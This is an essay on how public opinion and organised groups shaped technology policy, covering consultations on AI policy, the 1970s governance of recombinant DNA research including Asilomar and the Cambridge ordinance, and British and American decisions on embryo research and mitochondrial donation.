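Governments have invited the public to comment directly on AI policy, which ought to reduce their dependence on lobbyists and advisers. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) examined consultations in three countries. Australia's drew 510 submissions, the United States' drew 326, or about one for every million people, and Colombia's drew 73.

Hardly any consultation attracts a measurable share of the population, so the way officials ran these consultations is more revealing than the low turnout. Colombia's science ministry ran its consultation on a national AI roadmap from 29 January to 6 February 2024. More than half of the 73 respondents were academics, and only one counted as an ordinary individual. The ministry published the final roadmap six days after the deadline, with the draft's structure and content intact. It told Aaronson and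 Moreno that its staff had analysed and used the comments, but the roadmap didn't identify any resulting changes.

In the American consultation, a Commerce Department agency asked whether developers should publish powerful AI models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and allow anyone who has them to run it. The agency posed nine main questions with 52 sub-questions. Individuals sent 241 of the 326 comments, but the agency did not show in its report how any comment had affected its conclusions. Australia made more effort, with a two-month consultation, a virtual town hall for 345 people and eleven roundtables. Its government explained how submissions had led it to set up a temporary expert group, which ran until September 2024.

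Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive. They argue persuasively that officials failed to explain what they did with the comments, but it is less clear that officials should have changed policy to suit people who chose to write in. Anonymous commenters in the American consultation strongly favoured openly available AI, which isn't an obvious priority for a public that mostly thinks AI is moving too fast. A random survey would have measured majority opinion better, while the consultation was better suited to finding arguments and expertise that officials had missed.

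Social media gives legislators another, less formal source of opinion. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compared 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI to 1,477 tweets about AI from members of Congress between 2017 and 2019. It used keywords to identify tweets about innovation, ethics or competition with other countries, and tested whether an increase in one group's tweets predicted an increase in the other's.

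Members of Congress sent an average of 6.7 tweets about AI a week. In weeks when the public's tweeting was one standard deviation higher, a typical fluctuation, they sent about 1.5 more, or 22%. Congress's tweets predicted a rise of only 2% in the public's. A second model, which allowed for delays and included coverage in the *New York Times*, also indicated that the public led Congress. The increase in Congress's tweets was 20% for innovation, 13% for ethics, which could have been due to chance, and close to zero for international competition.

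Schiff's test may have missed some public influence on ethics, because Congress sent only about two tweets a week on the subject, too few to reveal a moderate effect reliably. People who use the hashtag #AI are also unlikely to resemble the electorate, and an outside event could prompt both them and Congress to tweet. Tweets measure attention, which is at most a first step towards a law.

However, the share of Congress's tweets about AI that discussed ethics rose from almost none to around half over those three years. Among the public's tweets, it rose from 5 or 6% to 8%. Legislators probably picked up the subject from some group other than the public, most likely the academics and civil society organisations that were already working on AI ethics.

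## Recombinant DNA in the 1970s: scientists, Congress and a city council

Academics also put genetic engineering on the American political agenda. In 1974 eleven biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop some of their experiments, although nobody had been harmed and few voters had heard of the work. Over the next three years a federal agency, Congress and the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, each tried to decide how the research should proceed.

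### Scientists call a pause

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have spliced together from different sources, usually different species. Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, describes a typical experiment:

1. Many bacteria carry small loops of DNA, called plasmids, alongside their main chromosome. A scientist extracts a plasmid and cuts it open with an enzyme.
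2. The scientist uses the same sort of enzyme to cut up DNA from another organism, such as a fly, a frog or a human being.
3. In a test tube holding both, some of the plasmids take up a piece of the foreign DNA.
4. The scientist puts these plasmids into bacteria, which copy the foreign DNA every time they divide.

The foreign DNA usually makes up less than a thousandth of the bacterium's total. But the bacteria multiply quickly, so a laboratory can obtain large amounts of a single gene to study. Some bacteria also make the protein that the gene encodes, such as human insulin.

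Concern about recombinant DNA began with an experiment that Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing in 1971. He planned to splice genes into SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and then put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, heard about the plan from Berg's graduate student and telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed the *E. coli* step. This account comes from *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) by Donald Fredrickson, who took part in the later controversy as director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, from 1975 to 1981.

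By June 1973 splicing had become much easier, and biologists at a conference in New Hampshire voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The Academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and eight others published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, that asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that can copy itself. The signatories also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and proposed an international meeting. They acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

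According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, scientists universally observed the moratorium. Some signatories had their own research to protect. Stanley Cohen, a plasmid specialist, reportedly threatened to write a rival letter when he learned that nobody from his field had helped draft the moratorium letter, and Berg then invited him to sign.

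### The meeting at Asilomar

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre on the Californian coast from 24 to 27 February 1975. The NIH paid most of the costs. Berg asked for suggestions but drew up the final invitation list himself. About 90 of the guests were American and the rest came from 12 other countries. Nearly all were molecular biologists, and a few were lawyers. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended.

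The organisers confined the meeting to accidents. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) says the meeting was held to review scientific progress and discuss how to deal with biohazards. In *CRISPR Democracy* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2015), Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha, who study science and its place in society, write that the organisers explicitly excluded ethics and deliberate misuse. They add that participants did not consider the release of modified organisms outside the laboratory, industrial production or who would own the results.

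Some biologists had asked for a wider discussion. Science for the People, a left-wing group funded by subscriptions and donations, sent an open letter signed by nine scientists at Harvard, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Boston University, who wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The participants received copies but did not formally discuss the letter.

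The expertise was uneven even on safety. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics of intestinal disease, asked the people who had drafted one set of rules how many of them had handled organisms that cause epidemics. They admitted they had too little experience. The meeting's most useful new idea was biological containment, which means working with bacteria or viruses so weakened that they would die outside the laboratory.

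On the last evening the lawyers described what courts and regulators might do to a laboratory after an accident. One suggested that the secretary of labour might end up with the final say over the research. In Fredrickson's account, this made the scientists more determined to show they could finish what they had started. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and the next morning the participants agreed overwhelmingly that the work should resume with safeguards. Only four or five opposed the statement as a whole, including James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure. He had signed the 1974 letter but now thought the restrictions unnecessary.

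The scientists did not reassure the public. Newspapers that had barely covered the subject ran alarming headlines, according to Time's *Doomsday*, and two months later Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings. He complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private."

### The federal guidelines

The NIH advisory committee first met the day after Asilomar and adopted the conference's statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. Fredrickson issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976, after a public meeting and written comments. The guidelines banned some experiments and assigned each of the others a level of physical containment.

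| Level | What the laboratory needs |
|---|---|
| P1 | The ordinary practices of a hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Safety cabinets for certain operations |
| P3 | Air that flows inward through the whole laboratory, so that less can escape |
| P4 | Airtight cabinets in which scientists work through fixed gloves, with further barriers around them |

A second scale, EK1 to EK3, covered biological containment. EK1 meant using K-12, a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. For EK2 and EK3, scientists had to weaken the strain further, for instance by making it depend on a nutrient that is scarce in nature, and submit data on its survival to the NIH. Riskier experiments needed a higher level on one or both scales.

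The guidelines had two obvious weaknesses. They applied only to institutions that took federal money, so a company could ignore them. The NIH was also regulating research that it paid for and wanted to succeed, with advice from a committee whose original 14 members were all scientists.

### Cambridge, Massachusetts

Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory. In February 1976 it placed a notice in the classified section of a local paper for a public meeting about the building work. The notice didn't mention recombinant DNA, and few people came. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how the dispute then spread. Several Harvard biologists thought the laboratory was unsafe, and worried scientists invited a city councillor to watch a university committee review the project. On 8 June a Boston weekly ran a cover story called "Biohazards at Harvard", which one of the mayor's secretaries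 noticed.

The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, was a populist who had been picking fights with Harvard for years and had once proposed turning its central lawns into a car park. His political base was industrial East Cambridge, and he strongly suspected that his own father had died of a disease caught at work in the city. Time reported his warning that something might crawl out of the laboratory, "such as a Frankenstein". He also asked, more practically, why anyone would do this work in one of the most densely populated cities in the country. When he asked the dean of Harvard's School of Public Health how he would feel if the laboratory were in his own town, the dean conceded that he would sympathise with the mayor.

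The council held two hearings before overflow audiences, the first on the day the NIH released its guidelines. On 7 July it voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on work at P3 and P4, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported at the time. It later extended the moratorium into the new year. The council relied on the city's ordinary powers over public health, which did not depend on who funded the research. The crowds showed that some residents cared a great deal, but not what most people in Cambridge wanted.

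The council also set up a review board. James Sullivan, the city manager, appointed local residents and explained why in the letter of appointment, City of Cambridge (1976). He had rejected a panel of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals, and a panel of scientists because the dispute was among scientists and few of them had an open mind. The members included a former mayor who sold heating oil, a nurse, an engineer, a physician, a social worker and Sheldon Krimsky, who taught urban policy at Tufts University. Krimsky sympathized with Science for the People, so the board was not quite as neutral as Sullivan intended.

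The members met twice a week for four months and ran the inquiry like a jury, according to Cambridge Day. They heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. They wanted proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt". Nobody could have supplied that in 1976, and they dealt with the remaining doubt by adding precautions. In January 1977 they unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with extra conditions. They considered the ethics of genetic engineering outside their remit, but insisted that decisions about risk should not belong to "the inner circles of the scientific establishment". George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, who supported it, both praised their work in The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Eventually*.

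On 7 February the council rejected an amendment by Vellucci to ban the research completely, as Dalton, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*, reported. It then passed the board's proposals by 9–0, with the mayor voting in favour. City of Cambridge's *Ordinance No. 874* (1977) went further than the federal guidelines in several ways:

- It applied to everyone in the city, including private companies.
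- It banned any experiment that needed more than P3 and EK2, and required at least EK2 for all work at P3.
- Laboratories had to test their organisms for resistance to common antibiotics and try to find out whether the bacteria were surviving in their workers' intestines.
- Each institution's safety committee needed a community member approved by the city, and a new city committee reviewed every proposal.
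- Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the city could close the laboratory.

The ordinance did have some effect. David Baltimore, an MIT virologist who had helped organise Asilomar, complained to the university that the ordinance forbade work the NIH allowed. Harvard scientists had to borrow laboratory space at MIT or elsewhere until their own P3 laboratory was ready. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist who expected the city's rules to delay him, instead carried out important gene-cloning experiments at Porton Down, a British biological warfare laboratory.

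### Why Congress passed nothing

By 1977 a committee of government agencies had recommended extending the guidelines to industry, and the Environmental Law Reporter (1977) described a near-consensus that Congress would legislate in some form. Members introduced 16 bills that year, and four subcommittees heard more than 100 witnesses, but no bill reached the floor of either chamber.

The two sides mostly agreed on safety standards, which nearly everyone expected to be the NIH's. They disagreed about who should enforce them and about preemption, that is, whether federal rules should override state and local laws on the same subject. Kennedy's bill would have created a new national commission and allowed stricter local rules. A rival House bill would have put the federal health department in charge of enforcement and limited what states and cities could add. Cambridge had made preemption a pressing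 issue, because researchers could now imagine dozens of cities with different rules.

Scientific societies lobbied hard. The American Society for Microbiology, which relied on members' dues and journal income, wanted uniform national rules and opposed a separate commission. *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, an article in *Reason*, a libertarian magazine hostile to regulation, reports that 137 delegates signed a letter against Kennedy's bill in June 1977 at the annual conference that had raised the alarm in 1973. Environmentalists, by contrast, wanted states and cities to remain free to set stricter limits. The Environmental Defense Fund and the Natural Resources Defense Council, both supported by members and foundations, had petitioned for public hearings in 1976. The activist Jeremy Rifkin and his supporters interrupted a National Academy of Sciences forum with chants of "We shall not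 be cloned".

Meanwhile, the scientific case for a law was weakening. Specialists at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 agreed that K-12 was harmless and that adding foreign DNA could not make it cause disease. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist who had argued in 1974 for tighter restrictions than Berg's, now asked the NIH to relax its rules. Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill that September.

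Opponents of regulation stood to gain from this reassuring news, but later experience has supported it. By 1983 thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant organisms, and Talbot reported that no hazard had been demonstrated. The new evidence probably mattered most because it arrived while Congress was deadlocked. Supporters of a law had not agreed on preemption or enforcement, and they no longer had an urgent danger to force a compromise.

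### Looser rules and a new industry

The NIH lowered most containment requirements in December 1978 and exempted the experiments it considered safest. It also expanded the advisory committee to 25 voting members, at least six of them with knowledge of fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment. From then on anyone could propose changes to the guidelines, which the NIH amended about every three months. Companies remained free to ignore the guidelines, but from 1980 they could submit their plans for approval, and many did.

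LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the committee, estimates in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that Asilomar and the guidelines delayed the research by two or three years at most. By about 1982 local institutions were handling what little oversight remained. A law passed in 1977 would have covered industry, which the guidelines never did. Because laws tend to persist once passed, it would probably also have been harder to relax than the guidelines, which were the kind of reversible choice that Collingridge recommended.

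In 1978 the Cambridge council accidentally repealed the city's recombinant DNA rules while passing another ordinance. The mistake was discovered in 1980 when Biogen, a biotechnology company with founders from Harvard and MIT, wrote to ask about opening a laboratory in the city. Biogen then worked with officials to revive and update the rules. The company accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but it did not want to reapply for permission every year after spending millions of dollars on a building. The council passed the new version 8–1 in April 1981, with Vellucci voting against it.

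Scheffler argues that strict but settled rules helped the industry. The Genetics Institute, another young company, first tried neighbouring Somerville, which had no ordinance. About 200 residents came to discuss the plan, and the city refused a permit and seemed ready to ban the research. The company left for Boston, then moved to Cambridge in 1982. By then Vellucci wanted the jobs and tax revenue. He privately told the company's chief executive that he would "roast" him at the public hearing but wanted him in the city. Banks and landlords later asked for proof of municipal approval before lending or renting, and the industry's association promoted Cambridge's ordinance as a model. By 2024, ninety communities in the Boston area had rules on recombinant DNA.

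In internal documents, Biogen described being near MIT or Harvard as of "key importance", and Californian companies grew quickly in towns with looser regulation, so the rules were not the main attraction. The ordinance probably had more influence on which side of a city boundary a company chose than on whether the Boston area had a biotechnology industry.

### Two readings of Asilomar

Admirers see the episode as responsible self-government. Walters concedes that the invitation list was narrow, but points out that nobody in 1975 could estimate the danger and that the scientists raised it before anyone was hurt. The pause and the early guidelines gave them time to find out how serious it was. The NIH committee's public meetings and published records also mattered.

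Critics of the meeting focus on who decided what it would discuss. Krimsky, who later wrote a history of the controversy, objected to how the organisers selected participants, limited discussion and treated dissent. He thought they could have sought nominations from specialists in infectious disease and invited environmental and workplace-safety groups, though he admitted that they might then have lost control of the issues. One participant, the biologist Robert Sinsheimer, complained within the year that nobody had explicitly considered the broader social and ethical implications (Inf'OGM, 2025). Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha argue that the meeting obliged everyone else to defer to scientists by reducing the matter to laboratory accidents, which scientists understood best. They also describe self-regulation as a tactic for avoiding legislation. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) identifies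 this approach to self-regulation as the meeting's real legacy, more than any specific rule.

Cambridge offers a partial test of whether ordinary citizens would have decided differently. Its board heard both sides for months and reached almost the same conclusion as the NIH, which suggests that the public could accept the scientists' answer on laboratory safety. But the city had asked the board only about public health, so its verdict does not show how citizens would have answered the questions that Asilomar left out. The critics have the better case on those questions. Modified crops, patents and the editing of human embryos all became political disputes later, after companies and researchers had invested heavily.

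The charge that Asilomar kept legislators out is less convincing. Some participants hoped it would, but publicity from the meeting helped get Congress involved, and the bills failed two years later for other reasons. Scientists had the most influence before 1975, when Berg and a few colleagues decided which dangers to raise and whom to invite.

### The fiftieth anniversary

In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar for four days. Luis Campos, a historian of science, and Drew Endy, a bioengineer, organised the meeting with support from the Science History Institute in Philadelphia, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. The programme covered much of what the 1975 organisers had excluded, including the use of engineered organisms outside the laboratory. It also covered newer subjects, such as combining biotechnology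 with AI and building synthetic cells from scratch.

Groups of participants wrote "entreaties", or appeals, instead of voting on a common statement. The organisers published any entreaty that at least 30 people agreed to sign or endorse, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*. Thirty was about a tenth of those present, so an entreaty could be published without majority support. Some entreaties concerned mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones.

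Despite the wider guest list, a group of civil society organisations, scientists and academics issued an open statement during the meeting challenging the democratic legitimacy of any policy proposals it might produce. GMWatch, a donation-funded campaign against genetically modified food, summed up their objection in the headline of *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025): scientists must not regulate themselves.

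## Embryo research and mitochondrial donation in Britain and the United States

The organisers of Asilomar had kept ethics off the agenda. Britain took the opposite approach to in vitro fertilisation (IVF), the creation of embryos outside the body. The first IVF baby was born in 1978, and in 1982 the government asked a committee of mostly non-scientists, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, what the law should let people do with human embryos. Parliament enacted the committee's central proposal in 1990, five years after the House of Commons voted heavily for a ban on embryo research. In 2015 Parliament also allowed mitochondrial donation, a treatment that changes a small part of the DNA a child inherits. The US Congress blocked the same treatment that year with a clause in a budget law.

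### Fourteen days

The Warnock report of July 1984 recommended allowing scientists to study embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation, under licence from a new regulator, and making it a crime to go further. At about 14 days the primitive streak appears, a line of cells that marks where the body's head-to-tail axis will form. Until then an embryo can split into twins, so some argued that it was not yet an individual. Warnock admitted that the exact number did not follow from biology. The law needed a limit that inspectors could check, and she said that "everyone can count up to 14" (quoted in BioEdge, *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research*, 2026).

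Few politicians liked the compromise. Most of those who spoke in the first debates that autumn opposed any embryo research, often with arguments taken from the abortion debate. In December the Ulster Unionist MP Enoch Powell introduced a bill to ban anyone from creating or using an embryo except to help an infertile woman become pregnant. On 15 February 1985 the Commons approved it in principle by 238 votes to 66. The Spectator's *Notes* (1985) said the vote had probably destroyed any chance of a law based on Warnock's report.

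Public opinion on embryo research is hard to gauge. One petition against it, from the Birmingham constituency of Edgbaston, had more than 3,000 signatures, according to Hansard (1985), Parliament's official record. Opponents of Powell's bill later collected 4,065 signatures on 13 petitions. But petitions are a better measure of organisation than of opinion. In a poll that April, 32% of people supported embryo research. In a follow-up question, nearly half of the opponents said they would favour it if it helped to eliminate genetic diseases, which raised support to 51%.

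Powell's bill had a majority but ran out of time. The Commons sets aside only a few Fridays a year for bills from individual MPs, so a controversial one usually needs extra time from the government. According to The Spectator's *Save Life and the Bill* (1985), the government's chief whip and the chairman of the Conservative Party voted for the bill, but most of the Cabinet abstained. Ministers gave it no extra time. On Friday 7 June a supporter proposed that the House sit until it finished the bill. Opponents had spent part of that day presenting petitions, and Hansard records that the supporter began at 2.15 pm, 15 minutes before Friday business normally ended. Hansard also records Ken Hargreaves, an MP who tried to revive the bill in October 1986, complaining that "the tactics of the minority" were defeating a huge majority.

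### Progress and the promise of embryo testing

Powell's bill would have outlawed much of the work of Peter Braude, Martin Johnson and Hester Pratt, three Cambridge researchers with a five-year grant from the Medical Research Council, the government's medical research funder. They began writing to MPs and newspapers in late 1984. *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD* (Theodosiou and Johnson, 2011) uses archives and parliamentary records to reconstruct what followed. Martin Johnson is the article's second author, so it is partly his account of his own campaign.

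After losing the February vote, the researchers asked the Medical Research Council for help, and it assigned a member of staff to the lobbying. In November 1985 they and their allies founded Progress, a campaign group for embryo research. Doctors, MPs and pro-choice women's groups had already joined the cause, and disability charities such as Mencap now supported it. Parents of children with genetic diseases also spoke in favour of it. Powell thought these parents were gullible and complained that they had displayed "their private griefs in lieu of logical argument".

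Progress concentrated on embryo testing, now called preimplantation genetic diagnosis (PGD). Doctors remove a cell or two from an IVF embryo, test the DNA for a genetic disease, and transfer the embryo to the womb only if it is free of that disease. Progress sent every MP a briefing in January 1988 that devoted five lines to IVF treatment and 28 to "preventing handicap".

This emphasis divided the other side. Powell approved of testing embryos, provided they were not created only for research. Some of his allies thought it wrong to discard any embryo, and the chairman of a lawyers' anti-abortion group withdrew his support for the bill. Hansard's *Unborn Children (Protection) Bill* (1985) records that the government told Powell his bill would prevent the research needed to make testing safe.

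When Progress's founders began promising embryo testing, nobody had done it in humans. Two Cambridge scientists had used it to choose the sex of rabbits in 1968, but few researchers pursued it for people, partly because doctors could already test a fetus during pregnancy. In July 1984 Anne McLaren, an embryologist on the Warnock committee, submitted a review that called it a last resort. In March 1985, a month after the vote on Powell's bill, she and a colleague wrote that the ability to avoid transferring severely abnormal embryos was "almost within the grasp of medical science". Powell challenged scientists to name the projects his bill would stop. Researchers held two meetings on human embryo testing in late 1986, and laboratory work soon increased.

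Theodosiou and Johnson conclude that the threat of a ban drove scientists to develop the technique. Their argument fits the timing fairly well, although it depends heavily on a few people. The main rival explanation is the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying tiny amounts of DNA that the first successful team used. But McLaren changed her mind months before the first paper on applying that method appeared, and nobody reported using it on a single cell until 1988. If Theodosiou and Johnson are right, Powell's bill changed reproductive medicine without becoming law, and in a direction that many of its supporters hated.

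### Did the campaign change minds?

The government eventually introduced its own bill, which set up a regulator and left embryo research to a free vote, in which parties do not tell their MPs how to vote. On 23 April 1990 the Commons rejected a ban on the research by 364 votes to 193. (*Embryo Experiments 1990 vote*, from the Christian Institute, a donation-funded evangelical charity, gives 366 to 195, apparently because it counts the two tellers on each side.) Five days earlier Robert Winston's team at Hammersmith Hospital in London had announced the first pregnancy after embryo testing. The team had selected female embryos for couples at risk of passing on diseases that mainly affect boys. Winston believed the news had "decisively altered" opinion in Parliament.

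The announcement could only have reinforced a majority that probably existed already. The House of Lords had voted for embryo research by 234 to 80 in February, two months earlier.

The 1990 majority for research could have formed without hundreds of MPs changing sides. Only 304 of the 650 MPs voted in 1985, compared with 557 in 1990. Votes for research rose by 298, while votes against it fell by only 45. The MPs who had not voted in 1985 and the 66 who had voted against Powell were together numerous enough to supply the whole 1990 majority. The 1987 general election had also brought in new MPs. The campaign may therefore have worked mainly by giving undecided or absent MPs a reason to vote for research, which is easier than converting opponents.

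In *The Embryo Research Debate* (1997), the sociologist Michael Mulkay argues that embryo testing was central to the result. In his account, supporters of research persuaded MPs that screening IVF embryos could more or less eradicate many genetic disorders, but made this their main theme only in the later debates. Theodosiou and Johnson found that supporters used this argument from the start. In the 1985 debate on Powell's bill, ten of the 11 MPs who spoke for research mentioned preventing genetic disease, yet their side lost by more than three to one. The argument alone was not enough then, but by 1990 supporters had spent five years repeating it to every MP, and they had the backing of charities and families and laboratory results to cite.

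One of the three main rival explanations for the reversal is that a government bill replaced a private one. This change mattered a great deal to the size of the vote and whether anything became law. Ministers guaranteed the time that Powell never got. Hansard records that Sir Geoffrey Howe, the leader of the Commons, arranged for the whole House to decide the questions of conscience because a small committee could not reflect the range of opinion. But the change doesn't explain which way MPs voted, since they were free to choose.

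Trust in the regulator is a weaker explanation for 1990, because the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) did not yet exist. Scientists and doctors had been regulating themselves since March 1985 through a voluntary licensing body set up by the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists. Five years without a scandal and the promise of a statutory regulator may each have reassured some MPs.

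MPs may also have wanted to protect IVF, which was producing growing numbers of babies. One of the petitions that MPs presented in June 1985, recorded in Hansard under the Labour MP Clare Short, said that Powell's bill would prevent many infertile couples from having children. But the bill allowed IVF as a treatment, and many opponents of embryo research supported IVF. In 1989 three quarters of the pro-research speakers in the Lords discussed genetic disease at some length, while half discussed infertility. The wish to protect IVF probably helped the campaign for research, but the campaign's own theme, genetic disease, seems to have mattered more.

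Elections had little influence on either vote. Because the parties let MPs vote as they chose, citizens had no party to reward or punish for the outcome, and their wishes reached MPs mainly through organised groups.

### Mitochondrial donation

The 1990 Act let scientists develop techniques that nobody had foreseen when it passed. One of them prevents mitochondrial disease. Mitochondria supply a cell's energy and have a little DNA of their own, which children inherit only from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can damage the brain, heart and muscles, sometimes fatally, and there is no cure. Testing embryos helps some women who carry such faults, but not those whose embryos are all likely to be badly affected.

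A team in Newcastle developed a method called pronuclear transfer for these women:

1. Doctors fertilise the mother's egg and a donor's egg with the father's sperm.
2. For some hours each fertilised egg holds its main DNA in two small packets, called pronuclei, one from the egg and one from the sperm. An embryologist removes both packets from the donor's egg and discards them.
3. The embryologist moves the parents' two packets into the emptied donor egg and leaves nearly all the mother's mitochondria behind.
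4. The embryo grows for a few days, and doctors transfer it to the mother's womb.

About 99.9% of the child's DNA comes from the mother and father, according to the NHS's Genomics Education Programme, and the rest comes from the donor. A girl born this way will pass the donor's mitochondria to her own children, so critics count the treatment as a heritable genetic change. The treatment also destroys a fertilised donor egg, which many opponents of embryo research consider wrong.

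In 2008 Parliament had given ministers the power to permit such treatments by regulation, so they needed only an approving vote in each House, not a new Act. They took several years to seek those votes. Expert panels convened by the HFEA reviewed the science in 2011, 2013 and 2014. Each time they found nothing to suggest that the technique was unsafe but asked for further experiments.

In 2012 the HFEA also consulted the public through a representative survey, in-depth discussion workshops, open meetings and an online questionnaire. In 2013 it told ministers that it had found broad support for the treatment under strict regulation. People who chose to fill in the questionnaire were more hostile than those the organisers had recruited. The recruited groups were the better guide to majority opinion, although few of these people could have had a view on mitochondria before someone explained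 the subject to them.

The Wellcome Trust, a medical charity funded by investments from the estate of the drug manufacturer Henry Wellcome, funded the Newcastle research centre and campaigned for the change in the law. So did the Lily Foundation, a donation-funded charity founded by the family of a baby who died of mitochondrial disease. Affected families met MPs and journalists. Wellcome's account of the campaign still centres on a mother from one of these families, Kat, whose younger daughter has the disease.

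The Commons approved the regulations on 3 February 2015 by 382 votes to 128, in a free vote after a 90-minute debate. Three weeks later the Lords rejected, by 280 to 48, a proposal to wait while a committee of both Houses examined the safety and legal questions. The regulator's credibility explains this outcome much better than it explains the one in 1990. By 2015 the HFEA had been licensing clinics for more than two decades, and MPs who worried about safety could approve the treatment in principle and leave the HFEA to decide on each patient. The government also supported the change. Families probably made the benefit more vivid, but it is impossible to say how many votes they won when so many other influences also favoured approval.

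The first full results came ten years later, in July 2025, when the Newcastle team reported eight babies born to seven women, including one pair of identical twins. According to Newcastle Hospitals, all were healthy at birth and none showed signs of mitochondrial disease. Live Science's *8 babies spared from potentially deadly inherited diseases* reports that eight of the 22 women who began treatment had become pregnant, one of whom had yet to give birth. Of 39 women for whom embryo testing alone was suitable, 16 had become pregnant.

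Three of the eight children had health problems. One had muscle jerks that stopped without treatment, one had a urinary infection, and one needed treatment for high blood fat and an irregular heartbeat, according to Medical Brief. None of these problems was clearly caused by the technique, but eight children, the oldest aged about two, are too few and too young to show whether it is safe. The Center for Genetics and Society, an American group that opposes heritable genetic modification and is funded by grants and donations, criticised the secrecy around the programme in *UK Researchers Announce Eight Babies Born Through Three-Person IVF, but Questions Remain*. A newspaper had reported the first births in 2023, two years before the team published its data.

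The 2015 vote changed what British doctors did, since mitochondrial donation had been illegal. Australia followed Britain and legalised it in 2022 (Davis, 2025, *Eight babies born in UK following mitochondrial donation*). The scientists expect to help only about 150 women a year.

### The American rider

In 2015 American regulators were considering the same treatment. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had commissioned the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, to study the ethics of embryos with three genetic parents. On 17 June, before the study was finished, members of the House of Representatives introduced a budget bill that would bar the FDA from spending money to evaluate the genetic modification of embryos. Reardon (2015), in *US Congress Moves to Block Human-Embryo Editing*, reports that the bill would also require the FDA to set up a committee that included religious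 experts to review the study.

President Obama signed a version of the ban into law on 18 December 2015. Less than two months later, the Institute of Medicine concluded in its report that trials of mitochondrial donation could be ethical under strict conditions, at first using only male embryos, since men do not pass on their mitochondria.

Robert Aderholt, an Alabama Republican who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for the FDA's budget, proposed the rider, although the Brown Daily Herald's *Ban on ‘mitochondrial replacement’ dooms children, experts say* (2018) describes it as having no known sponsor. The Charlotte Lozier Institute, the research arm of a donor-funded anti-abortion organisation, credited him in *CLI Vice Pres. Dr. Prentice on Human Embryo Genetic Manipulation* the day before the rider became law. The Herald article has a point about the lack of public debate. The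 clause was one provision in an enormous law that funded most of the federal government, so a member of Congress who objected to it could only vote against the whole package and risk a government shutdown.

The rider is unusually effective because its wording prevents trials from starting by default. A company or university that wants to test a new treatment on people must first apply to the FDA, and the trial can normally begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. A trial might therefore have gone ahead if Congress had only stopped the FDA from reviewing applications. The text for the 2026 financial year, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2025), also bars the FDA from acknowledging an application for research in which somebody intentionally creates or modifies an embryo "to include a heritable genetic modification". Any such application legally counts as never received,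 so the trial cannot start. The clause doesn't mention mitochondria, but the FDA applies it to mitochondrial donation as well as to gene editing.

The rider applies to one year's funding and expires every 30 September unless Congress renews it, which Congress has done ever since. It came closest to disappearing in 2019, when Democrats controlled the House and Sanford Bishop, the subcommittee's chairman, left it out of his bill. A few months earlier, a Chinese scientist had announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, to worldwide condemnation. On 4 June Aderholt proposed restoring the clause, and the full committee agreed by voice vote, so there is no record of how each member voted.

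Bishop told colleagues he had been torn, but he accepted the rider as a safeguard until the health policy committees dealt with the subject, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019). Nita Lowey, the committee's Democratic chair, objected that it "amounted to a blanket denial" regardless of an application's merits, but still accepted it. BioCentury's *House committee votes to reinstate human germline gene editing ban* (2019) reports that several Democrats asked for a study of mitochondrial donation. The rider also had support outside the anti-abortion movement. The Center for Genetics and Society welcomed the rider's return in *What Rider?* because it feared a market in genetically enhanced children.

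The ban immediately set back some researchers. A team at Oregon Health & Science University was about to submit a proposal to study mitochondrial donation when the clause appeared, according to OPB's *Oregon researchers frustrated by federal genetic testing block*. The United Mitochondrial Disease Foundation, a patient charity, said it was "very disappointed".

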